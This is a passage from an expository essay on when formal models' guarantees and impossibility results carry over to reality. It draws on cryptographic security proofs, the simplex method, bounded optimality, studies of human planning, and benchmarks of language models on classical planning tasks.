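- To help with design, a model has to rank the options correctly. If a map shows every street 10% too short, the shortest round on the map is still the shortest round in the town.
- To support a guarantee, a model has to cover whatever can really happen, as far as the proof depends on it.
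- To support an impossibility result, a model may be kinder than reality but not harsher. If the shortest round is 20 km and the robot's top speed is 5 km/h, no planner can finish in under four hours. This calculation ignores traffic lights, but traffic lights would only make the round slower.

### Guarantees and impossibility results

Let R be the set of situations that can really arise, and M the set of situations in the model. A guarantee is a theorem that some method succeeds in every situation in M. It carries over to reality if R ⊆ M. An impossibility result is a theorem that no method succeeds in every situation in M. It carries over if M ⊆ R, because a method that succeeds in every situation in R would also succeed in every situation in M.

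Adding situations to a model therefore makes a guarantee apply more widely, but it makes an impossibility result less informative about any particular situation. Bylander's theorem covers every compact planning problem, including many that a delivery firm will never face. It shows that no single method can solve all of them quickly unless every problem in PSPACE can be solved quickly, but the firm's problems may still be easy.

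A formal model also has to be realistic about which methods can be used. An impossibility result rules out a goal in practice only if it covers all of them. For example, no deterministic learner can keep its regret low against a hostile opponent, but a learner that chooses at random can. A guarantee is useful only if someone can run the method, and Solomonoff's predictor can't be run because it is uncomputable.

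A guarantee can hold even if parts of the model are false. For example, if an engineer enters a robot's weight as 40 kg when it is really 60 kg, a proof that never uses the weight is unaffected.

### Which problem a system solves and how

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of analysis in *Vision* (1982), and one of his examples was a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds prices, and we can explain why addition is the right operation for a shop. At the algorithmic level, it represents prices as decimal digits and adds them from the right, carrying where necessary. At the implementation level, it is made of gears or circuits.

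A claim about which problem a system solves can be true even if every proposed explanation of how the system solves it is false. Suppose an engineer observes that a delivery robot always drives the shortest route through 20 addresses. The robot can't compare all the routes, since there are about 10¹⁸ of them, but it may find the shortest one in another way. The engineer's claim is enough to predict where the robot will drive, but predicting how long it will take to decide requires a model of the algorithm, and perhaps of the computer too.

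### An attacker with unrealistic powers

Under the standard definition, a secure blockcipher must look like a random permutation even to an attacker who can get any strings they choose encrypted, which is far more control than most real attackers have.

Rogaway admits that these powers are unrealistic but defends the definition as useful. AES, a widely used blockcipher, seems to meet it, and cryptographers can use the definition to design simple methods and prove them secure. Nobody has shown that the weaker and more natural definitions are as useful. He adds that the definition was never meant to describe what an attacker can do in any particular application.

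Rogaway (2016), in *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography*, gives an example of such a method, the CBC-MAC. It produces a short tag that proves who sent a message. The sender scrambles the first block of the message, adds the result bit by bit to the second block, scrambles the sum, and continues in this way. The last result is the tag. Suppose an attacker sees the tags of q messages, each m blocks long, and then tries to forge a tag for a new message. If the blocks have n bits, her chance of success is at most

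(the cipher's insecurity) + 2m²q² / 2ⁿ,

where the cipher's insecurity is the advantage that a roughly equally fast attacker can get against the cipher itself. AES has 128-bit blocks, so a message of one kilobyte has 64 = 2⁶ blocks. After a billion such messages, or about 2³⁰, the second term is 2 × 2¹² × 2⁶⁰ / 2¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁵⁵, which is negligible. With 64-bit blocks, the same amount of traffic gives 2¹¹. A probability can't exceed 1, so the theorem then guarantees nothing.

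Because real attackers can do less than the attacker in the definition, the guarantee covers them too. But the theorem is useful only if AES withstands this unrealistically strong attacker, and nobody has proved that it does. I think Rogaway's defence succeeds mainly because cryptographers have tried to break AES for about 25 years without refuting this assumption.

The theorem also assumes that all messages have the same length, and this assumption is essential. Suppose the attacker sees a one-block message X with tag T. She can send a two-block message whose blocks are X and X ⊕ T, where ⊕ means adding bit by bit with 1 + 1 = 0. Scrambling the first block gives T. Adding T to the second block gives X, and scrambling X gives T again. So T is also a valid tag for the new message, and she has forged a tagged message without finding any weakness in the cipher.

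### The dispute over random oracles

Some cryptographic proofs rest on an assumption that is certainly false. Many protocols use a hash function to condense strings into short digests. The random-oracle model replaces the hash function with an oracle, a public random function that everyone, including the attacker, can consult. The oracle returns a random output for each new string and the same output whenever that string is repeated. Cryptographers prove a protocol secure in this model and then replace the oracle with an ordinary hash function. Bellare and Rogaway turned this idea into an explicit design method in 1993. The method often leads to simpler and faster protocols than the known alternatives.

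But a real hash function is a fixed program, so it isn't random. Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi proved in *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* that some schemes are secure with a random oracle but insecure with any real hash function in its place. Roughly, such a scheme treats an incoming message as a program and reveals its secret key if the program correctly predicts the oracle's answers. No short program can predict a random function, but once a real hash function replaces the oracle, an attacker can get the key by sending that function's code. No sensible engineer would build such a scheme, and cryptographers disagree about how much that matters.

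The dispute is part of a wider one about the value of proofs in cryptography. In *Another look at "provable security"*, Koblitz and Menezes (2007) argued that the theorem-proof approach often has limited relevance to the field and frequently leads to confusing and misleading papers. They thought intuitive arguments were sometimes convincing enough to justify rejecting what the formal results seemed to imply.

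The article appeared online before it was printed, and Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, replied that intuition is least reliable when there is an attacker, who acts after the designer has finished and usually does something the designer didn't expect. He accuses Koblitz and Menezes of arguing that if a scheme is provably secure, a slightly different scheme must be secure too. But if the proof is the only reason to believe the original scheme is secure, and the proof depends on one particular bit, no one can assume that removing that bit is harmless.

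Goldreich also argues that when provably secure schemes were broken, the fault often lay in the definition of security rather than the proof. For example, some definitions required only that an attacker could not recover the whole message. A scheme that encrypts only the second half of the message meets that requirement. The example is contrived, but Goldreich thinks contrived examples often show a conceptual mistake more clearly than realistic ones, which contain distracting details.

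For the same reason, he takes the contrived schemes that fail without a random oracle seriously. He considers the random-oracle model a good sanity check but would prefer to abolish it, because people mistake it for evidence of security. Rogaway had defended the model two years earlier, arguing that a proof in it is still a proof, and that the usual model is unrealistic too, since real computers take time, use power and leak radiation. In *The Random Oracle Model* (2015), Koblitz and Menezes discuss two schemes whose only security proofs rely on random oracles or a similar idealisation.

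Rogaway's comparison doesn't settle the matter, because an engineer can shield a computer that leaks radiation, but no choice of hash function would make the schemes that Canetti and colleagues constructed secure. But Goldreich goes too far when he denies that a proof with a random oracle is any indication of real security. Such a proof rules out every attack that would work regardless of the hash function, so a successful attacker has to exploit the details of a particular one. Passing a sanity check that can catch real mistakes is at least weak evidence of security, though not a guarantee.

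### What the SSH proof left out

SSH is a protocol for logging in to remote computers securely. In 2002 Mihir Bellare, Tadayoshi Kohno and Chanathip Namprempre analysed the part of it that encrypts and authenticates data. They showed that this part, as specified, did not meet the usual definition of privacy, but proved several slightly modified versions secure. In 2009 *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH*, by Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, described attacks that recovered parts of encrypted messages from real SSH software. One of the versions proven secure in 2002 would also have been vulnerable if programmers had implemented it in the obvious way.

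The theorem was correct, but its model differed from the software. In the model, encrypted messages have no length field and arrive whole, and the receiver reports every failure in the same way. In reality, data can arrive in pieces, and the receiver has to decrypt a length field at the start of a message to find out where the message ends. It therefore acts on decrypted data before checking that the data is genuine. An attacker could learn something about the text by watching whether the receiver waited for more data and how it reported an error.

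The attacks rarely worked. One recovered 14 bits with probability 1 in 16,384, and another recovered 32 bits with probability about 1 in 262,000. They also caused the connection to close. But the variants were supposed to reveal practically nothing, even to a powerful attacker.

In Marr's terms, the model and the software agreed at the computational level, since both turned encrypted data into the right message or rejected it, but they took different steps to do so. The attacker in the model was very powerful in some ways. She could, for example, choose messages for the sender to encrypt, but she couldn't send half a message and wait. A guarantee requires R ⊆ M, and a single real situation missing from the model violates this condition, however many imaginary ones the model includes.

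Some natural repairs would have failed as well. Making two of the error reports look the same stopped the 14-bit attack but not the 32-bit one. Removing the length checks would have made the attacks succeed more often. Even a different way of combining encryption and authentication, which cryptographers had proved secure in general, would have been vulnerable.

Another version from 2002, which used a method called counter mode, resisted the attacks, but the original proof couldn't assure this because it didn't cover them. Paterson and Watson (2010), in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, therefore extended the model. Their attacker can deliver data in small pieces, which the receiver stores until the decrypted length indicates that the message is complete. They proved that SSH with counter mode is secure in this model, under reasonable assumptions about its components. They said in a talk that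 they wanted the new proof to cover a much wider range of attacks, including those of 2009.

Software makers had already begun to prefer counter mode, but not everyone updated their servers. For *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites*, Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues scanned the internet in late 2015 and found 130,980 servers that were still vulnerable.

### The simplex method and smoothed analysis

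A model can also be too pessimistic. Suppose the firm wants to divide its robots' hours among districts to deliver as many parcels as possible, given limits on battery charge and working time. If the total and all the limits are linear, this is a linear program. The permitted solutions form a shape with flat sides, and at least one corner is a best solution. The simplex method starts at one corner and moves along edges to better ones until it can't improve any further. A pivot rule determines which edge to take. In practice, the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem.

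In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty published a problem on which the method takes exponentially many steps. In one version, x₁ lies between 0 and 1, each later variable xⱼ lies between xⱼ₋₁/4 and 1 − xⱼ₋₁/4, and the aim is to make the last variable as large as possible. With two variables, the corners are

(0, 0), (1, 1/4), (1, 3/4) and (0, 1).

An edge leads directly from the first corner to the last, which is the best. But if the pivot rule is to change the first variable, in order, that brings an improvement, the method visits all four corners. With three variables it visits eight, and the last variable rises through 0, 1/16, 3/16, 1/4, 3/4, 13/16, 15/16 and 1. Each additional variable doubles the number of corners, so with 50 variables the method visits about 10¹⁵.

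Worst-case analysis is right about how the simplex method performs on its hardest inputs, but misleading about the problems people actually solve. Someone who relied on it might have abandoned the method, which is still an essential part of linear programming software even though other methods are guaranteed to run in polynomial time. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers showed that the simplex method takes polynomial time on average for random problems, but random problems look very different from real ones.

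Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, combined the two approaches. An opponent chooses the hardest problem it can, and then chance changes every number in it slightly. If A stands for the numbers in the problem, G for random noise with standard deviation 1, σ for the size of the noise and T for the number of steps, the smoothed running time is

max over A of E[T(A + σG)],

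where E is the average over the noise. With σ = 0 this is worst-case analysis, and as σ grows it comes closer to average-case analysis. Spielman and Teng proved that, for a version of the simplex method, this quantity is polynomial in the size of the problem and 1/σ. One interpretation is that hard problems are rare and isolated, so a small random change almost always leads to an easier one.

Bach and Huiberts (2025), in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, reduced the upper bound for d variables and n limits to the order of

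σ^(−1/2) d^(11/4) (log n)^(7/4).

Making the noise a hundred times smaller makes this bound ten times larger. They also proved that some problems with very many constraints need about σ^(−1/2) steps whatever the pivot rule, apart from factors that depend on d and the logarithm of 1/σ, so nobody can improve the exponent of σ in general.

An optimal bound can still be a poor explanation. Bach, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, point out three differences between the noisy problems and real ones:

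- In most real problems, fewer than 0.1% of the numbers that multiply the variables are nonzero. The noise makes all of them nonzero. Adding noise only to the nonzero numbers doesn't help, because the Klee-Minty problem then remains exponentially hard for one common pivot rule.
- Software manuals recommend entering data as precisely as possible, because rounding can slow the software down. In smoothed analysis, more noise gives a better bound.
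- The numbers in a real problem can depend on each other. In one well-known test problem, changing the coefficients of a single limit independently by as little as 0.1% makes the original solution violate that limit by 150% on average.

Bach and colleagues propose "by the book" analysis, which models the software as well as its input. They first read the source code of two linear programming solvers, studied the manuals of two others, and spoke to developers. They found that solvers usually accept solutions that violate a limit by about one millionth. Solvers also add random noise of a similar size, for instance to the limits, to speed up the search. Users are told to choose units that keep the numbers within a moderate range.

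The researchers then built a model with these features and proved a polynomial bound. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the expected number of steps is at most of the order of

d^(3/2) √(M ln n / η),

where M measures the width of the set of permitted solutions and η is the size of the solver's noise. The proof doesn't change the numbers that multiply the variables, so it also covers problems in which most of them are zero.

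This is a better explanation because solvers really add the noise that the model describes. It also fits an observation that developers couldn't explain, that larger perturbations seem to work better. But the model still makes unrealistic assumptions, including exact arithmetic and a pivot rule that the researchers chose to make the proof manageable. For 1,000 variables, 2,000 limits, a set about as wide as a unit cube and noise of the usual size, the formula gives more than a billion steps, while solvers typically need thousands. So the result may help explain why the method doesn't take exponential time, but it can't predict how long a solver will run.

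### Finding the assumption that matters

Suppose a seller tells the firm that her planner provably delivers every parcel by noon. The firm can ask:

- Where does the proof use each assumption? One way to find out is to drop an assumption and look for a counterexample, as with the CBC-MAC and messages of different lengths.
- What can enter or leave the real system that the model doesn't include? For SSH, the answer was partial messages and visible errors. For the robot, it might be a customer who stops it in the street to ask for a parcel early.
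- If an assumption is false, is reality harder or easier than the model? Overestimating travel times is safe for a guarantee of punctuality, but underestimating them is not.
- Who has to make the assumption true? An older definition of encryption required fresh random bits for every message, and Rogaway reports that programmers routinely failed to supply good ones. A later definition needs only a number that never repeats, which a simple counter can provide. If the planner needs an accurate map every morning, someone has to update it.
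- Did the assumption come from observation or from the needs of the proof? Bach and colleagues recommend choosing assumptions before looking for a bound. An assumption that someone added to complete a proof may still be true, but the firm should check it separately.
- What happens in practice when the assumption changes? An engineer could switch off a solver's noise and count the steps on real problems. If the count hardly changed, the noise would not be what makes the solver fast on those problems, even though the theorem would still be true.

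## Planning models compared with people and machines that plan

The standard planning models penalize actions but not the time spent choosing them. A delivery robot that doesn't find the best route until six in the evening has still solved the formal problem, even though its parcels are late. Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault in the models.

### The dispute over limited computation

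In *Do the Right Thing* (1991), Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald argued that formal models that ignore limits on computation cannot be the basis of a science of AI. Hertzberg and Thiébaux disagreed in *Turning an Action Formalism Into a Planner* (1994). They held that a theory of action describes what an ideally rational agent would conclude about the effects of its actions, and that people should account for the limits when they interpret the output of a planner that has run out of time. They asked only for "correctness in the limit", meaning that the planner returns a correct plan given enough time, and that if it stops early, one can describe how far its plan falls short.

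In one example, a robot moves a cup from a table to the floor, where it may land upright or tip forward. A planner that stops early might return a single step, moving the cup, which succeeds only if the cup lands upright. With more time, it could add a step for when the cup tips. The theory of action does not include time, but one can use it to work out which outcome the short plan omits.

A standard that ignores computation can therefore be useful, but it doesn't help a designer choose between two planners that are both correct in the limit. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, point out that a chess program may be certain to find the right move but take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

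Pollock raises a different objection in *Against Optimality*, that outside toy problems there is no best plan to find. Suppose an office robot has to deliver a document to either of two offices. Delivering to office 1 is worth 10, delivering to office 2 is worth 8, and recharging the battery is worth 5. The plan "office 2, then recharge" is worth 13, so it beats the plan "office 1". But "office 1, then recharge" is worth 15, and the robot can beat that by adding another useful errand to the plan for office 2. A robot that adopts a plan only when no competing plan is better will therefore never adopt one.

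Adding the same errands to both deliveries gives a reliable comparison only when errands don't interact. In that case, delivering to office 1 is better, by 15 to 13. But if the charger is next to office 2 and using it on the way saves 3, delivering to office 2 is better, by 16 to 15. To be sure of the comparison, the robot would have to consider everything else it might do. Pollock thinks this is hopeless for an agent such as a planetary rover, whose knowledge and goals keep changing. He proposes "locally global planning", in which an agent judges a small plan by whether it improves the whole of what it has already decided to do.

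Pollock concedes that comparing plans directly may work for a mail-delivery robot in a carefully restricted setting. A Markov decision process (MDP) is such a setting, because each policy covers every state and the designer has already decided what matters. His argument shows that someone has to restrict the setting in this way before "the best plan" has a meaning.

### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian distinguish four standards of rationality:

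- A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it knows. Choosing takes time, so no real agent can do this except in trivial environments.
- A calculatively rational agent eventually returns the action that would have been best when it started to deliberate.
- A metalevel rational agent finds the best combination of computation and action for each decision.
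- A bounded optimal agent runs a program that does at least as well as any other program its machine could run.

If L is the set of programs that machine M can run, and V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of running program l on M in environment E, a bounded optimal program is

l* = argmax over l in L of V(l, M, E).

Suppose the best route for an urgent parcel always takes 300 seconds to drive. A full search finds it in 60 seconds. A quick rule takes one second and finds it on easy mornings, but on tricky mornings the rule chooses a route of 500 seconds. A third program spends five seconds checking which kind of morning it is, then uses the rule or the search accordingly. If 80% of mornings are easy, the total times in seconds are:

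| Program | Easy morning | Tricky morning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full search | 360 | 360 | 360 |
| Quick rule | 301 | 501 | 341 |
| Check, then choose | 306 | 365 | 318 |

The program that checks is the best of the three on average, though it is not the fastest on either kind of morning. A robot that used the rule on easy mornings and the search on tricky ones, without checking, would average 313 seconds. To be metalevel rational, the robot would have to do this, which requires knowing what kind of morning it is without spending any time finding out. Russell and Subramanian therefore compare programs instead of single decisions.

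This definition answers Russell and Wefald's complaint because it takes time spent thinking into account. It also avoids Pollock's endless series of better plans, because a machine with limited memory can run only finitely many programs. If the designer can score each program over the robot's whole working life, at least one has the highest score.

A bounded optimal robot may still plan badly, because bounded optimality is a standard for how well a program uses a given machine. If a robot's computer can run only two programs, one that stands still and one that drives into a canal, standing still is bounded optimal. Another weakness is that the best program depends on the environment. If 95% of mornings were tricky, the full search would average 360 seconds and the program that checks would average about 362.

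Finding the best program can also be harder than the planning problem itself. Russell and Subramanian could find it for a simple class of machines, which they illustrate with an automated mail-sorting facility. For harder cases they define a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. Roughly, a program has this property if speeding up its machine by some constant factor would let it do as well as the best program does on the original machine.

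This weaker property makes it possible to handle unknown deadlines. Suppose a planner gives better answers the longer it runs, but has to know its time limit in advance. The robot can run it for one second, then two, then four, and so on, keeping the last finished answer. Whenever someone interrupts the robot, the last finished run lasted more than a quarter of the time that has passed. On a machine four times as fast, the robot would therefore do at least as well as it would have on the original machine if it had known the deadline. But the firm has to buy the faster machine, and a designer who knows only that some constant factor exists cannot say how fast that machine must be.

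### Plans as resources for improvising

Many planning researchers make claims about people as well as machines, though a standard for machines can be useful even if people don't meet it. Pollock, in *The Logical Foundations of Goal-Regression Planning in Autonomous Agents* (1998), writes that people generally plan by working backwards from their goals. For example, someone who wants to light a fire needs a match and tinder, so they look for ways to get them. He admits that his description rests on little more than common sense and introspection.

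For *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman filmed newcomers using a photocopier with a computerised help system. Its designers had assumed that users carry out a plan, so the system displayed instructions for the step the user seemed to have reached. But it could detect only a few of the user's actions, such as pressing a button or closing the lid. When a mistake looked like the expected step, the system went on to the next instruction, and the user discovered the problem only later.

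Suchman used the example of a canoeist above a stretch of rapids to explain how people use plans. The canoeist may decide to keep left and pass between two rocks, but on the water she responds to the current with whatever skills she has. The plan gets her into a good position to use those skills. Suchman concluded that plans are resources for improvised action and do not control it.

Philip Agre and David Chapman tried to build a machine that worked without plans. Their program Pengi (1987) played a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. At each moment it chose an action based on what it could currently detect, such as the bee that was chasing the penguin. Agre and Chapman later compared plans to directions given to a stranger, which are useful only because the stranger can interpret them as they go.

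Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon replied in 1993 that none of this conflicted with the usual view of thinking as the manipulation of symbols. They defined a symbol as a pattern that stands for something, which included Pengi's internal marker for "the bee that is chasing me". They added that conventional systems can also react to their surroundings and revise their plans. Agre and Suchman answered in the same issue of *Cognitive Science*. A major difficulty with Vera and Simon's reply is that their definition of "symbol" is so broad that hardly any system could count as evidence against their view.

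Suchman's evidence counts against the claim that people execute fixed sequences of actions, but it is weaker against models whose solutions are policies, because a policy responds to what happens. A POMDP could represent the help system's uncertainty about what a user had done. But designers would have had to list the possible mistakes in advance, and Suchman's users got into situations that nobody had listed.

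### How far ahead people look

Psychologists have long debated whether expert players look further ahead than novices or mainly judge positions better. Bas van Opheusden and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied this with a game where players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. The game has about 10¹⁶ positions, too many for anyone to search, but its rules are simple enough for researchers to fit a detailed model to people's moves.

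Because the game has an opponent, they fitted a search through moves and replies instead of an MDP. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* describes how the model chooses a move:

1. It scores each position by a weighted sum of features, such as two connected pieces with room to grow.
2. It repeatedly extends the line of play that currently looks best for both players, and drops branches with low scores.
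3. It adds random noise to the scores and ignores some features at random, which imitates lapses of attention.

Van Opheusden and colleagues estimated the model's parameters from each player's moves and found that estimated planning depth increased with experience, both over several laboratory sessions and among people who played a mobile version. According to *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, the average laboratory player's search corresponds to 636 rounds of expansion, or looking about five moves ahead.

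Planning depth is estimated because nobody can observe it directly. A player who looks far ahead but judges positions badly may choose the same moves as one who looks less far ahead but judges them well. The estimates are more credible because the fitted model also predicted how long people thought and where they looked. The researchers also measured playing strength separately from the model, using wins, losses and draws against five levels of computer opponent (*Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*).

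The model still misses some regularities in people's play. To find them, researchers trained neural networks on people's moves and compared the networks' predictions with the model's. They then tested new mechanisms that the comparison suggested.

People don't always search this deeply. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* compared the five-move model with people judging unfamiliar games, and proposed a simpler evaluation and a shallower search to describe them. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, people had to collect gems in problems that required looking one to eight steps ahead. At each of the eight difficulty levels, the planner that looked exactly as far ahead as necessary best matched people's initial plans.

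The last result would be surprising if people had to plan first to find the right depth, because that would take the effort a shallow search is meant to save. The experiment doesn't explain how people find the right depth. Comparing eight planners also shows only which one is closest to people's behaviour, and all eight could be poor descriptions of it.

### What people leave out

People can also save effort by simplifying the problem. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, studied this with an MDP in which people move a dot through a maze. The planner first chooses a construal c, a set of obstacles to take into account, and then computes the best plan π(c) for a maze that contains only those obstacles. The value of the construal is

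VOR(c) = U(π(c)) − |c|,

where U(π(c)) is how well the plan works in the real maze and |c| is the number of obstacles considered. For example, it pays to consider a van that blocks the shortest route if ignoring it would cost more than one step. It doesn't pay to consider a van in a street that no sensible route uses.

In the first experiment, 161 people each solved twelve mazes with seven obstacles each and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. Ho and colleagues divided the 84 obstacles into those the model would probably include and those it would probably leave out. This division agreed fairly well with people's average ratings, with an effect size of 0.52, where 0 means no relation. When the model's probability of including an obstacle was one standard deviation higher, people's awareness of it was 0.13 higher on a scale from 0 to 1.

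To test whether people simply remember what they pass, Ho and colleagues designed mazes with obstacles that were far from the best path but still mattered for choosing it, for instance by blocking a tempting alternative. They asked 78 people which of two obstacles had been in the maze, and the model predicted their accuracy and confidence. In control experiments, 88 people looked at the same patterns without planning, and 80 followed a marked path. The model still helped explain the planners' answers after the researchers accounted for what the control groups remembered.

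They also tested ten rival predictors, including some based on heuristic search and on distance from the path. On each of nine measures, removing their model from the combined analysis caused the largest or second-largest loss of fit. This is good evidence that people attend to what matters for their plans. But a correlation with an optimal model is not enough to support the paper's claim that people balance complexity and usefulness "optimally".

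The model also doesn't explain how people save effort. To find the best construal of a maze with seven obstacles, the researchers' program tries all 2⁷ = 128 sets of obstacles and solves a planning problem for each, which takes far more computation than planning once with all seven. Ho and colleagues say that this procedure is not meant to describe the mental process, so their theory belongs to Marr's computational level, which concerns the problem people solve and not the steps they take.

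The mazes also don't settle the dispute with Suchman, because nothing in them changed unexpectedly and people could see or uncover everything relevant. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) extends the approach to driving, which resembles Suchman's rapids more than a maze does. In driving, the construal includes some cars and leaves out others.

### A simple planner wins a competition

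Machines can also do well with a simplified problem. In 2004 the International Planning Competition held its first contest for planning with uncertain actions. The winner, FF-Replan, by Sungwook Yoon, Alan Fern and Robert Givan, ignored the probabilities. It replaces each uncertain action with actions that have only one possible result, either by keeping only the most likely result or by treating each possible result as a separate action that the planner may choose. The classical planner FF then finds a plan and, like other replanning programs, FF-Replan plans again after an unexpected result.

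Iain Little and Sylvie Thiébaux argued in 2007 that flaws in the benchmark problems made probabilistic models seem not worth the trouble. In most of these problems, a surprise only caused a delay, as when a gripper drops a block and has to pick it up again, so replanning was enough.

FF-Replan chooses badly in some small, specially constructed problems. In one, someone is stuck on a roof because the ladder has fallen. If she calls for help, somebody will certainly put the ladder back. If she climbs down without it, she has a 40% chance of a fatal fall. FF-Replan makes her climb because that plan is shorter, but replanning cannot help after a fatal fall. In another, a car has a 50% chance of a flat tyre after each stretch of road. The direct road has no spare tyres, but a longer one has enough that the car always arrives. If the direct road has five stretches, a flat tyre at any of the four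 stops on the way strands the car, so it arrives with probability (1/2)⁴ = 1/16.

Little and Thiébaux called problems "probabilistically interesting" if they met certain conditions, including that a planner can reach dead ends but could have avoided them. Real tasks can have such dead ends, since robots can break parcels and run out of battery. If avoidable dead ends were rare in real tasks, it would be fair to object that the definition merely selects problems that favour probabilistic planners. The 2004 result is still informative about tasks without avoidable dead ends, for which a designer can skip estimating probabilities.

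Geffner credits competitions with separating ideas that look good from those that work. FF-Replan's victory shows that this depends on the problems the organisers choose. The 2008 contest included the tyre problem, and its winner, RFF, still used classical plans but planned for likely surprises before it started to act. Geffner also describes a replanning method for partial sensing that provably reaches the goal in a bounded number of steps under certain conditions, including the absence of dead ends.

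### Language models on classical problems

Researchers test language models on classical planning by giving them a written description of the actions, the initial state and the goal. The model returns a plan as text, and a separate program checks whether the plan is valid. The score is the share of tasks for which the model returns a valid plan, with no credit for a plausible explanation.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new tasks, 45 from each of eight domains. One domain is Blocksworld, where a planner has to rearrange stacks of blocks, and another is an elevator that carries passengers. The language models had one attempt per task and no tools. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory. In a second version, the researchers replaced every name with a random string:

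| Planner | Original names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

An older model, GPT-3.5, solved none, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's result contradicts the claim, common until 2024, that language models cannot plan. Its lead of 11 tasks over Scorpion Maidu is small and uneven, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 tasks about making sandwiches for children, compared with Scorpion Maidu's 23, but only 16 tasks with planetary rovers, compared with 31. Corrêa and colleagues also note that the language models need far more computation. DeepSeek-R1 alone takes more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory, while the classical planners run on one processor core and often finish in seconds. The number of tasks solved does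 not reflect this difference, which a test of bounded optimality would take into account.

In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied plan length. They tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld tasks that require digging blocks out of towers and stacking them. The model found optimal plans with over 100 target blocks, while the classical planners began to struggle at about 25.

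In most of these tasks each tower holds at most one target block, so a formula gives the length of the shortest plan. Each covering block takes two actions to remove, and each target after the first takes two to stack. With three targets under four, three and two blocks, the shortest plan has 2 × 9 + 2 × 2 = 22 actions. A planner that uses this strategy hardly needs to search. When the researchers put two targets in each tower, so that the simple strategy no longer sufficed, the success rate stayed at about 58%, but the share of tasks solved optimally fell from 21% to 10%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the model tracks the optimum almost perfectly, since even in the simpler tasks only about a third of its valid plans were optimal.

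### Why researchers rename the actions

Renaming leaves the states, actions and shortest plans of the formal problem unchanged, so a program that uses only the problem's structure does equally well, as the classical planners in the table do. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, Huang, Cohn and Lipovetzky (2024) changed "pick-up" to "attack" and "stack" to "overcome" in Blocksworld. Their trained model then produced no valid plans and tended to write the original actions instead. It had learned something about Blocksworld but not how to plan from a description.

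In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed a growing share of the words in 40 Blocksworld tasks, drawn from a set in which every task could be solved in at most ten steps. The older model Qwen 2.5-72B solved 27 tasks with the original names and 16 with all the names changed. The sample is small, but the tasks were identical apart from the names, so differences in their structure cannot explain the drop.

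Scores on renamed tasks can still overstate what a model works out from the description, because the model may recognise the task. When Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning, they found that it often recognised four of the eight domains despite the random names. If it then relied on memory, renaming should have lowered its score less in those domains than in the four it never recognised. But it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 and from 141 to 134. Memory of familiar puzzles is therefore unlikely to explain most of its success.

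Renaming the terms in a planning problem tests how much a planner depends on familiar words. This matters to a firm whose engineers label actions with codes such as "A17". A lower score after renaming doesn't show that a model cannot plan, because people would probably also find it harder to "attack" an object until "harmony" holds than to pick up a block with an empty hand.

### Acting step by step

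*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) compares planning in advance with acting one step at a time. It describes 50 tasks in ordinary language, ten of them impossible, and checks every action against a hidden formal model. The study ran 1,800 trials using four language models, six ways of prompting and three kinds of agent. At least one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, was older, so the scores are weak evidence about the newest systems.

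The best combination solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it planned in advance, but no agent solved more than 40% when it acted step by step. An agent acting step by step could still have read the task, written a complete plan, and carried it out within the step limit, so the drop must come from how the agents behaved. They changed the state much more often than they inspected it, and most failures came from attempting an action whose precondition did not hold. The photocopier's help system in Suchman's study failed in a similar way, by going on to the next step when the last one had gone wrong.

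The agents and planners also recognised impossible tasks in fewer than 10% of trials, although they almost never gave up on solvable ones. A score based only on solvable tasks would not show this failure. If the firm asks for a parcel from a room that nobody can open, it wants the robot to report the problem, not keep trying the door.

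## Learning theory compared with children and neural networks

Children learn to speak mostly by listening, and large neural networks can classify photographs that were not in their training data. Both facts seem to conflict with theorems about learning. By Gold's theorem, no single learner can identify all finite languages and also an infinite one from examples alone. The classical guarantees for random samples do not seem to explain why a network with more adjustable numbers than examples does well on new data. The theorems are correct, so the conflict must come from how people applied them.

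### Gold's theorem and children

Many psychologists hold that children, like Gold's learner, get no reliable information about which sentences are wrong. Johnson reconstructs the argument that led from there to innate knowledge, roughly as follows:

1. If nothing limits which languages children can guess, they cannot learn a natural language unless they also receive examples of wrong sentences.
2. Children receive no such examples.
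3. Children do learn natural languages.
4. So something limits which languages they can guess.
5. They need this limit too early to have learned it, so it must be innate.

A textbook chapter, LibreTexts' *Underdetermination and Innateness*, calls the difficulty "Gold's paradox" and gives innateness as one way out.

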